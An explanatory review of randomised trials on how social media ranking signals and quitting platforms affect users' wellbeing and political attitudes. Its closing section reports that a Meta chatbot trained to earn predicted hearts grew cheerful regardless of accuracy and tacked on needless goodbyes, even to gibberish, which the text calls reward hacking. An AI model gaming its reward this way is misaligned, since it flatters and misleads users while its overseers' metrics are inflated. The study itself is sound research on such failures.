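An average can also hide harm to a minority. Studies in this literature usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. Suppose a new ranking raises the wellbeing of 95% of users by 0.05 standard deviations and lowers that of the other 5% by 0.95. The average change is zero, but a typical person in the harmed group has fallen from the middle of the distribution to about the 17th percentile. Researchers can find such a group if they know which users to examine, which is why Moehring and colleagues want platforms outside the United States to be required to measure and publish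 harm to at-risk groups. Finding such a group takes far more participants than detecting an average effect, and the search fails if the researchers recorded nothing that the vulnerable users have in common.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Most research on social media and mood is correlational, which makes it a poor guide to cause and effect, because unhappiness may itself lead people to scroll more. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) applied the usual correlational methods to data from their own randomised trial. The estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when they used data on the same people over time.

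*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports the four-week Facebook trial mentioned earlier, which took place before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers recruited users through advertisements and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts. The advertisements reached 1.9 million people, of whom 2,897 entered the randomisation. The wellbeing comparison covers only 1,637 people because it excludes anyone who wanted $102 or more to deactivate.

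Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. In the final survey they reported more happiness and life satisfaction, and less depression and anxiety, than people who had stayed. They scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index combining the wellbeing measures. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They continued to use Facebook less after the payments stopped.

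During the same weeks, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues texted participants to ask about their happiness, main emotion and loneliness. The replies slightly favoured leaving Facebook, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The same participants gave a clear answer when they looked back over the month. One explanation is that the text messages were brief and noisy. Another is that people looking back fill gaps in their memory with what they believe, and many believe that quitting Facebook is good for them. The participants knew whether they had left, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

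### Five extra weeks before the 2020 election

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a trial about twenty times larger. They worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, under an agreement that gave unpaid academics the final say over the analysis and barred Meta from blocking publication. Meta placed invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users in the United States. Participants had to use the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to leave it for $25 a week. The final samples were 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram, well under 1% of those invited.

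The researchers paid a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone went through a deactivation and thought of themselves as part of the same study. The trial therefore measures the effect of five more weeks away. Before and afterwards, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, from "never" (0) to "all of the time" (4). The researchers reversed the scores for depression and anxiety and averaged all three into an index.

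On a typical day during those five weeks, 15 to 20% of the six-week group still used the platform, compared with about 90% of the other group. The researchers therefore scaled up the results to estimate the effect of staying off entirely. For Facebook, this means dividing the raw difference of about 0.052 by 0.87, which gives 0.060.

| Improvement from leaving, in standard deviations | Facebook | Instagram |
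|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happier | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Less depressed | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Less anxious | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The Facebook result for the index is very unlikely to be due to chance. If leaving Instagram had no effect, a difference as large as the one observed would occur about 1.6% of the time. But the researchers had planned to examine 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. Correcting for this raises the Instagram figure to 14%, above the 5% threshold they had set in advance.

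These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th to the 52.4th percentile of emotional state. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". A review cited by Allcott and colleagues found that psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. (The paper prints those two percentages in the opposite order.) An individual user probably wouldn't notice such a change, but the total effect across a platform with hundreds of millions of users could still be large if it lasted.

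Leaving may help some groups more than the averages suggest. For women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group of Instagram users. For Facebook, the larger gains were among people over 35. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned this breakdown by age and sex, and the differences among the four Instagram groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Instagram result is a good reason to run a trial on young women, but it doesn't yet establish that Instagram harms them more than other users.

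Drop-out doesn't seem to explain the Facebook result. People in the six-week group were about two percentage points more likely to complete the final survey, but the Facebook index still shows an improvement when the analysis assumes those extra people were the happiest in their group and leaves them out. The Instagram index doesn't pass this test, although its happiness question does.

The survey's timing also complicates the result. People regained access to their accounts on 4 November, but the final survey ran until the 18th, so someone who answered on the last day was describing four weeks, including two after their access returned. Those four weeks also included an election. The other group's mood was 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse in this survey than before the trial or in December, and staying away offset more than half of that temporary decline. Leaving might improve mood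 less in a calmer month, but Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between people who were more and less involved in politics, which is some evidence against that idea.

### Smaller trials, and reviews that disagree

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated effects on wellbeing ranged from 0.02 standard deviations in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 in a trial of 140, with a weighted average of 0.11. Trials this small produce results that vary widely, and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones.

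Reviews that pool many trials reach different conclusions, partly because they pool different outcomes. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten trials with 1,491 participants. Cutting down or quitting reduced symptoms of depression by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41), after an adjustment for unpublished results. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), a review limited to people who quit completely, found no significant change in positive mood, negative mood or life satisfaction, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site.

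In the 2020 trial, which is larger than all of these trials put together, happiness improved more than depression did. This counts against the conclusion that leaving social media relieves symptoms without making people happier. The reviews also differ in which trials they include and in whether people quit or only cut down, so the choice of measure may not explain why their results differ.

The length of the break may also help explain why results differ. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review covered 27 experiments and found an overall effect indistinguishable from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed it in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, arguing that it had ignored how long people stayed away. A critical blog post, *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, splits Ferguson's own figures by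 duration. Single-day breaks average −0.18, meaning that people felt worse, one-week breaks +0.02 and longer ones +0.20. That pattern makes sense if people miss an app at first and benefit later. The post also reports an average of +0.27 for trials that measured mental health and −0.12 for those that didn't. Longer trials may be more likely to measure mental health, so the two splits may partly reflect the same difference between trials. The abstinence review found that four weeks away did no more good than one, so the role of duration is still unsettled.

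The 2020 trial deserves the most weight because it was large and because both groups went through a deactivation, which reduces the risk that one group told the researchers what it thought they wanted to hear. It suggests a small average benefit for adults over about a month. There is much less evidence about children. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025), a review of 32 articles covering 5,544 people, included only studies of adults or college students. The participants' average age was 23, and 70% were women.

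### Leaving a product changes more than the ranking

None of these trials changed a feedback signal or its weight, so they test only the effect of using the product.

Harm from using social media needn't come from ranking, as Facebook's early history shows. Allcott and colleagues describe a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 to estimate that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so an engagement-ranked feed can't have been the cause. Students may have been comparing themselves with classmates' profiles, which they could have done however a feed was ranked.

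A null result wouldn't show that ranking for engagement is harmless either. The 2020 trial tracked app use on a subset of participants' phones. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps barely changed. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only 9 fewer on their phones overall. They spent much of the time on other apps instead, including TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter, which also choose what to show people. If ranking for engagement did equal harm on every platform, people who moved from one to another would feel no better, and the trial would find no effect.

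The harm from ranking could also be larger than the benefit of leaving. Suppose that contact with friends on a platform improves a user's wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations and that the ranking lowers it by 0.16. Leaving removes both effects, so her wellbeing rises by only 0.06. Fixing the ranking while keeping the contact would raise it by 0.16. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem* tests cutting down rather than leaving. People who used social media for at least two hours a day reduced their use for two weeks, mainly by doing less passive viewing, but the platforms still ranked posts for them as before.

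### Paying to keep it, and paying for everyone to lose it

In the 2018 trial, the median participant wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, but those who gave it up felt slightly better on average. If wellbeing is pleasure, many participants had asked to be paid to do something that would improve their wellbeing. A desire theorist could reply that they cared about things other than their mood, such as keeping up with the news, and those who left did know less about it. Both views could be partly right. After the break, those who had left valued Facebook less than those who had stayed, which suggests that some of the original price reflected habit or a mistaken forecast of life without it.

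Another possible reason is that leaving alone is different from leaving when everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, using real payments. They asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed, after the other participating students at their university had been paid to leave, and as part of a deactivation covering all participating students. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation at any university where they could recruit two thirds of students.

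| Average for active users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave while others stay | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| Leave after other participants leave | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participants leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for all to leave | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues explain the switch from wanting money to offering it with a short model. Let u(1, X) be the value of using the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) the value of not using it while they do. They set u(0, 0), a world in which nobody uses it, to zero. The usual measure of what a product is worth to someone, and the value of its existing at all, are then:

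value of having access = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the product existing = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = u(1, X)

Economists normally assume that the number of people using a product doesn't affect non-users, which would make u(0, X) zero and the two values equal. For TikTok they are $55 and −$24, so u(0, X) is −$79. On average, these students behaved as if being left out of TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it would cost them $79. For Instagram the figure is −$53. Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "product market trap" for cases where people keep using a product they wish didn't exist. When asked why they did this, students most often cited fear of missing out.

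Social media can also affect people who have never joined. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that the average student, with non-users included, would pay $43 to remove TikTok from campus.

Fear of missing out doesn't explain everything in the table. Students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok once the other participants had gone, so in the model's terms using it was worth $63 more without their fellow students than with them. Bursztyn and colleagues think a taste for exclusivity may be part of the reason. A general dislike of big technology companies, or of seeing other people on their phones, can't explain the negative figures for TikTok and Instagram. When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, students valued the existence of maps less than their own access to them, but still gave it a large positive value.

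The sample limits how widely the finding applies. Only 57% of the students who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people open to leaving may be unusually tired of the platforms. Many also doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, and the average estimate of its chance was about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so the doubts probably weakened the measured result. The study also recorded only what students said they wanted and did not measure their mood in a world without TikTok.

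The experiment nevertheless weakens the argument that users who keep coming back must be benefiting. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on an impulsive self to explain how people could return to something that was bad for them. In a product market trap, even rational people with perfect self-control return, because leaving on their own would be worse. Such a trap also lets companies raise retention by making life harder for people who don't use the product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so everyone in a conversation can see who doesn't have an iPhone. A system that learns from return visits can't distinguish people who came back because the product improved from people who came back because being without it became worse.

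## What changing a feed's ranking signals does to its users

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only which posts they see. Several teams have done this on Twitter (now X), Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. Some measured the posts themselves or how readers felt straight after seeing them, and a few measured satisfaction with the feed or wellbeing weeks later.

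### Twitter's picks against the newest tweets

Over two weeks in February 2023, when Twitter ranked tweets mainly by predicted engagement, Milli and colleagues compared the algorithm's first ten tweets with the ten newest. They asked participants whether they wanted more tweets like each one, what its author seemed to feel, and how it made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also asked whether it attacked the other side and whether it made participants think better or worse of each side. People could take part once in each of four waves, and the 806 participants took part 1,730 times in total.

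Each person rated both sets, so differences between people can't explain the results. The table shows the algorithm's effect compared with the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | content |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 | content |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 | content |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | content |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | content |
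| Reader's anger | +0.27 | momentary feeling |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 | momentary feeling |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 | momentary feeling |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | momentary feeling |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 | momentary attitude |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 | momentary attitude |

Political tweets account for much of the anger. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological set.

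The readers' happiness also rose, so engagement ranking may not simply make people feel bad. It seems to favour tweets that provoke any kind of feeling, and anger by far the most. The algorithm also showed readers a larger share of political tweets from the other side, 16% compared with 11% in the chronological set, and readers came away liking their opponents less.

Users wanted the algorithm's picks slightly more than the chronological tweets overall, but they wanted its political picks less than the chronological political tweets. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ for politics. It is weaker evidence about any particular signal, because the algorithm differed from the chronological feed in many ways at once, including by showing tweets from accounts that people didn't follow. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the weight on replies, on likes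 or on something else produced the anger.

The study also can't show whether anyone's life got worse. The standard deviations in the table describe how much reactions vary from tweet to tweet, so a rise of 0.27 in anger isn't comparable with the 0.06 improvement in emotional state from leaving Facebook. Participants rated each tweet as they read it, and the study didn't compare groups who used different feeds over time, so it can't show whether the anger faded quickly or lasted.

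### Sorting the same tweets by what people wanted

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated and gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed, with ties broken at random.

The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the tweets Twitter picked, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The feed was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

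Milli and colleagues largely avoided this with a small change to the rule. When two tweets tied on stated preference, they put the one without hostility first. Readers got just as much of what they had asked for, with far less divisive content and without the narrowing of viewpoints. Ties are common because the only possible scores are 1, 0 and −1, so many tweets could be reordered without lowering the score.

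These gains are probably close to the best possible from so small a pool, because the feed used people's actual answers, while a platform would have to predict them for posts nobody had rated. Some of the emotional improvement was also to be expected, since people are more likely to want more of the tweets that pleased them. However, the feed drew on only twenty tweets, about half of them already chosen by Twitter's algorithm, and a real system could find larger gains by searching thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side. The analysis was exploratory and measured only content and momentary feeling, and nobody used the new feed.

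### Facebook's 2018 bet on comments

Facebook is the best-known example of a company reweighting its signals for the sake of wellbeing. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for us, while passively reading or watching may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

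Leaked documents described by the Wall Street Journal in 2021 show how the company turned this aim into a points system. A significant comment counted as much as 30 likes, and a reaction or plain reshare as much as 5. These values were then multiplied by factors that depended on how the two people were connected. The system rewarded signs of effort and closeness, regardless of whether a long comment was sympathetic or insulting.

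According to the Journal, Facebook's own data scientists warned that the change was having unhealthy side effects on political and news content. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had become more negative in response, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. That estimate may not be reliable, since a party has an interest in blaming an algorithm for its tone.

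The angry reaction provides a cleaner test because Facebook changed its weight separately. According to the Washington Post's 2021 account of the documents, Facebook lowered this weight from five likes to four in 2018, before the 2020 cut to one and a half. By 2019, staff had found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook set the weight to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists reported that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook didn't change.

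The company, since renamed Meta, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. An engineering executive added that people will find ways to exploit anything a system optimises. The reply is fair, but a ranking weight can make a feed angrier without being the main cause of national divisions, and the leaked findings support only the claim about the feed. They concern what people saw and how much they used the site. They do not show whether the users whose wellbeing Zuckerberg had cited felt better or worse.

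### Ranking Reddit by comments

If comments are the problem, the effect should be clear in a feed ranked only by expected comments. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) estimated what such a feed would do in Reddit's largest politics community, where people share news articles and argue in the comments.

Popular articles rise to the top, so it's hard to tell whether a high position causes comments or results from them. To separate the two, Moehring used a public copy of Reddit's code to recalculate the score that orders the posts. When one post's score just overtakes another's, the two swap places although they are almost equally popular. Comparing posts on either side of that line isolates the effect of position, and shows that moving from second place to first brings 43.6% more comments. He combined this result with a model of which articles each user tends to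 comment on to simulate other rankings.

Under the simulated engagement ranking, people who normally commented on articles from credible publishers continued to do so, while those who normally commented on articles from less credible publishers saw even more of them. The share of negative comments rose slightly on average, with the largest increases among users who preferred less credible publishers. The ranking therefore widened the gap between users, which the average doesn't show.

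Moehring also simulated rankings that gave credible publishers extra weight. The strongest version reduced total comments by 5.0%. A milder version reduced them by 2.0% and raised the average user's share of engagement with highly credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points, more than half of the possible gain. Facebook's experience with the angry reaction also suggests that a company may lose little when it first moves away from a bad signal. However, the study didn't test its rankings on live users, and it measured content and engagement rather than wellbeing. People may enjoy reading unreliable news and feel no worse for it, whatever its effect on their knowledge of politics.

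### Weeks and months with a chronological feed

To look for slower effects, researchers have to leave people on a different feed for some time. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and co-authors worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content. Their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not detectably change, in surveys that ran from two weeks to three months after the trial began.

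These trials measured content, engagement and political attitudes, so they can't settle whether changing a feed's ranking affects wellbeing. They show that a large change in the feed can leave people's general attitudes unchanged. They also suggest that Twitter's results don't fully apply to other platforms. Facebook's algorithm, like Twitter's, showed people more political content from both sides than a chronological feed did, but on Facebook the larger increase was in posts from the user's own side.

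Gauthier and colleagues ran a trial on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement, and asked participants about their life satisfaction. X let users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In the end, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

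The algorithm again changed what people saw. The posts it showed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 for those in the chronological feed. It showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 21% more from entertainment accounts. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on current political issues more conservative. Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on wellbeing, and switching it off had no significant effect on political opinions.

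Turning the algorithm on changed users politically, but turning it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people who tried the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists it had shown them, and those accounts then appeared in their chronological feed as well. The wellbeing results may be affected in the same way. If a user had followed twenty accounts that made her anxious during years on the algorithmic feed, seeing the same accounts in chronological order for seven weeks might do little for her, even if the algorithm had caused the problem.

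People who had chosen the chronological feed before the trial also tended to be older, better educated and heavier users of X for news than those who hadn't. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers couldn't rule out differences in personality. The comparison that comes closest to testing whether algorithmic ranking does harm is switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed, so it involves an unusual quarter of users.

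### Pushing hostile posts down the feed

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one removes the useful parts of the ranking along with the harmful ones. Researchers can now test narrower changes without a platform's permission by using a browser extension. The extension intercepts the posts a site is about to display, sends them to the researchers' server, and reorders them.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as support for political violence or hostility to the other party, and flagged any post with at least four. In effect, the researchers added a new signal to X's ranking. They gave it a large negative weight for some participants, which cut exposure to flagged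 posts by 91%, and inserted extra flagged posts for others, which raised exposure by 23%. Two control groups saw their feeds in the usual order. The trial lasted ten days, including a three-day baseline, and 1,256 people completed it.

Short surveys inside the feed asked people how they felt, on a scale from 0 to 100. Anger fell by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 when hostile posts were pushed down, and anger rose by 5.1 and sadness by 4.4 when people saw more of them. Neither change affected calm or excitement. The symmetry is persuasive because a fault in the design would be unlikely to produce opposite errors of similar size. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't adjusting their answers to please the researchers.

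In the control group of the first experiment, the survey appeared just after a flagged post. In the treated group, it appeared in the same position, but the flagged posts had been moved further down. The measured difference in emotions between the groups therefore reflects how people feel straight after seeing a hostile post, and the average effect over a whole session may be smaller. At the end of the trial, when participants reported the emotions they had felt while using social media that week, the groups did not differ significantly. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived.

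This is the reverse of the 2018 Facebook trial, in which text messages during the month showed little change but the survey at the end showed an improvement. People who quit Facebook knew they had done so and may have expected to feel better, while people whose feeds were quietly reordered had no reason to expect anything. Expectation may not explain the Facebook result, but the possibility is a reason to value trials in which participants can't tell which version they have.

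Reports conflict on how the change affected people's use of X. The 2024 paper found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, while The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. The 2024 trial was designed to answer a political question, and its evidence on feelings was a by-product. The team is now looking into re-rankings designed to improve mental health, according to Stanford University (2025), where several of the researchers work.

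### Five alternative feeds over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest re-ranking trial to measure wellbeing. The team invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might make social media better for society, chose three entries and added two of their own. They tested all five simultaneously on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension on their computers and saw either one of the five new rankings or the platforms' usual one.

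Two of the five feeds only changed the order of posts and comments. One moved up those that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and the other also moved down those with insults or moral outrage. Two more feeds replaced political posts, one with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value, and the other with posts that defied political stereotypes. The fifth inserted news from reliable outlets.

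Participants answered the WHO-5 wellbeing questions when they joined, in the week before the November election, and again in January. The average effect on wellbeing across the five feeds was close to zero, at −0.003 standard deviations. The estimates for individual feeds were also small, ranging from −0.016 to +0.013. Although the trial ran for six months, the January survey came only three to four and a half months after the new rankings started.

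The new feeds did reduce dislike of the other party, by 0.027 standard deviations, and slightly increase trust in other people. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that such changes, though small, are worth having because they compare well with those in earlier experiments. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but time on X rose by 0.32. The rise on X, under a ranking designed by outsiders, suggests that X's own ranking did not maximise the time people spent there.

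Satisfaction fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of survey answers. The survey asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had an experience that affected them badly, or seen something they thought was bad for the world. Satisfaction fell most with the feed that added news (−0.068) and the one that challenged stereotypes (−0.064). The feed that moved constructive posts up and insults down showed no significant decline.

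Two of the feeds that their designers considered prosocial made users' experience somewhat worse. This is plausible, since news in an election season is often grim and having one's assumptions contradicted can be unpleasant. Replacing engagement with a worthier target therefore doesn't automatically serve the user. A score for reliable news or for bridging political divides is also a proxy, chosen for its expected benefit to society, and it can rise without users being better off, as clicks can.

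The trial also repeated Piccardi and colleagues' question about feelings in the moment, asking people inside the feed whether reading the platform that day made them angry, sad or disgusted. It found no effect, but its estimate was so imprecise that it could easily have missed one as large as theirs, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

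*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found a clear effect on mental health, in a direction few people would have predicted. The trial followed 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer. For a randomly chosen group, a browser extension hid every post and comment that a classifier rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The posts below then moved up. This is like giving toxicity a negative weight in the ranking so large that no other signal can outweigh it.

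After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression in that group had worsened by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group. The difference was 0.7 points on the GAD-7, an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, and 1.0 point on a depression scale from 0 to 27. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms remained higher in a survey at twelve weeks.

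For a second control group, the extension hid the same proportion of posts at random, and their mental health didn't change. This makes it less likely that the harm came simply from the annoyance of gaps in conversations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the treated group became less aware of what the people around them were saying and fighting about. Their loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than big accounts. The harm was 0.17 for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. The treated group also came to think less well of themselves compared with others, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

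A user whose cousin posts furious messages about politics every evening may find them tiresome, and would probably tell a survey that she wanted fewer. If the messages disappear, her feed is more pleasant, but she no longer knows what is on her cousin's mind. The change could therefore make her less angry in the moment but worse off in the long run. In that case, a test that measured only anger would make the change look like an improvement.

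This result calls for caution because the effect is more than twice as large as that of leaving Facebook altogether, which is a lot to attribute to removing rude posts from a desktop browser. The sample is also small, and small trials that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Stray and colleagues moved toxic posts down using the same family of classifiers, with many more participants, and found an effect on wellbeing of +0.003 for that feed. Perhaps the results differ because their users could still scroll down to those posts, or perhaps the WHO-5, which asks about good spirits and energy, misses changes that symptom scales detect. Until someone repeats the hiding experiment on a larger sample, its result is best treated as a serious warning against assuming that a nicer feed makes people happier.

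### How large an effect the trials could have missed

"No significant effect" can mean that there was no effect or that the trial was too weak to detect one. The published standard errors and P values are enough to roughly calculate the range of effects that fit each result. In this table, a positive number means better wellbeing.

| Change to the feed | Last wellbeing survey used | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
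|---|---|---|---|
| X, algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.03 |
| X, algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | −0.03 | −0.10 to +0.04 |
| Five alternative feeds, averaged | 3 to 4½ months | 0.00 | −0.04 to +0.03 |
| Toxic posts hidden | 6 weeks | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 |

On these figures, switching X's algorithm off for seven weeks is unlikely to improve the average user's wellbeing by even 0.05 standard deviations. The figures don't rule out moderate harm from switching it on for people who aren't used to it, because only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed.

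The result for the five alternative feeds looks just as precise, but participants had little exposure to them. The extension worked only on computers, where participants averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms combined. In the 2020 trial, people who left Facebook gave up 37 minutes a day and their wellbeing rose by 0.06 standard deviations. If the benefit were proportional to time, removing eight and a half minutes would raise wellbeing by about 0.014, which is less than the feed trial's standard error of 0.019. A new ranking could therefore have removed all the harm from those minutes without the survey detecting it. The benefit may not be proportional to time, but the calculation shows why a precise null result on one device is weak evidence about the effect of making the same change on every phone.

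Trials on so few users also can't detect how the people who write posts would adapt. Stray and colleagues suggest that journalists and politicians might change what they post if widely used rankings favoured constructive content. They think this could matter even more than the other things their trial missed, phone feeds and users' influence on one another. If the Polish party's account is accurate, Facebook's 2018 weights made the party's posts more negative for everyone who saw them, including people using chronological feeds. The same problem affects the Twitter comparison. By 2023, people posting there had had years to learn what the algorithm favoured, so it may also have caused some of the anger in the chronological feed.

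## What training on user approval does to a chatbot

Meta has also tested new weights on real users of its Meta AI chatbot. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3), so the differences between them can be attributed to the reweighting.

### What a reward for hearts rewards

The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When a new user gave hearts to an extra 10% of the first day's replies, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that giving hearts makes people return, since users who like a chatbot from the start are likely to do both.

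The heart predictor was good at forecasting changes in hearts. Han and colleagues gave the same 10,000 prompts to ten candidate versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on hearts, and also tested each version with real users. Across the versions, the correlation between the average predicted score and the change in hearts was 0.95. However, the predictor was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and it tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Training on this score therefore favours cheerful replies whether or not they are true, and leaves accuracy and safety to the other rewards.

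In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The first and last rows of this table show what the chatbot produced or received in use, and the middle rows come from offline tests.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
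| Unsafe replies on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users rarely give hearts, so these percentages describe small numbers. Out of a million replies, about 1,000 got a heart with the baseline version, 1,097 with the lower weight and 1,280 with the higher one. The training made the chatbot's tone more positive in general, but the evidence that users liked the change comes from at most 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 95% range for the smaller rise is 0.7% to 18.7%, and it should probably be wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, when one person may have sent dozens.

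Helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a difference in scores into how often annotators would prefer one reply to another. If the scores are still on the scale that the formula uses, annotators would pick the baseline's reply over the heart-trained one about 52% of the time at the lower weight and 56% at the higher one, where the score fell by 0.25. Most users would struggle to notice either difference in a single conversation.

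Unsafe replies rose by slightly more than one percentage point, and tripling the weight on hearts made little further difference. Needless refusals became slightly less common.

### Needless goodbyes

Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. The chatbot also began ending conversations. People often leave a heart as they sign off, so in the data used to train the predictor, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot could therefore raise its predicted score by saying goodbye, whether or not the conversation had gone well, which is an example of reward hacking. In the worst cases, the version with the highest weight answered a string of gibberish with repeated farewells.

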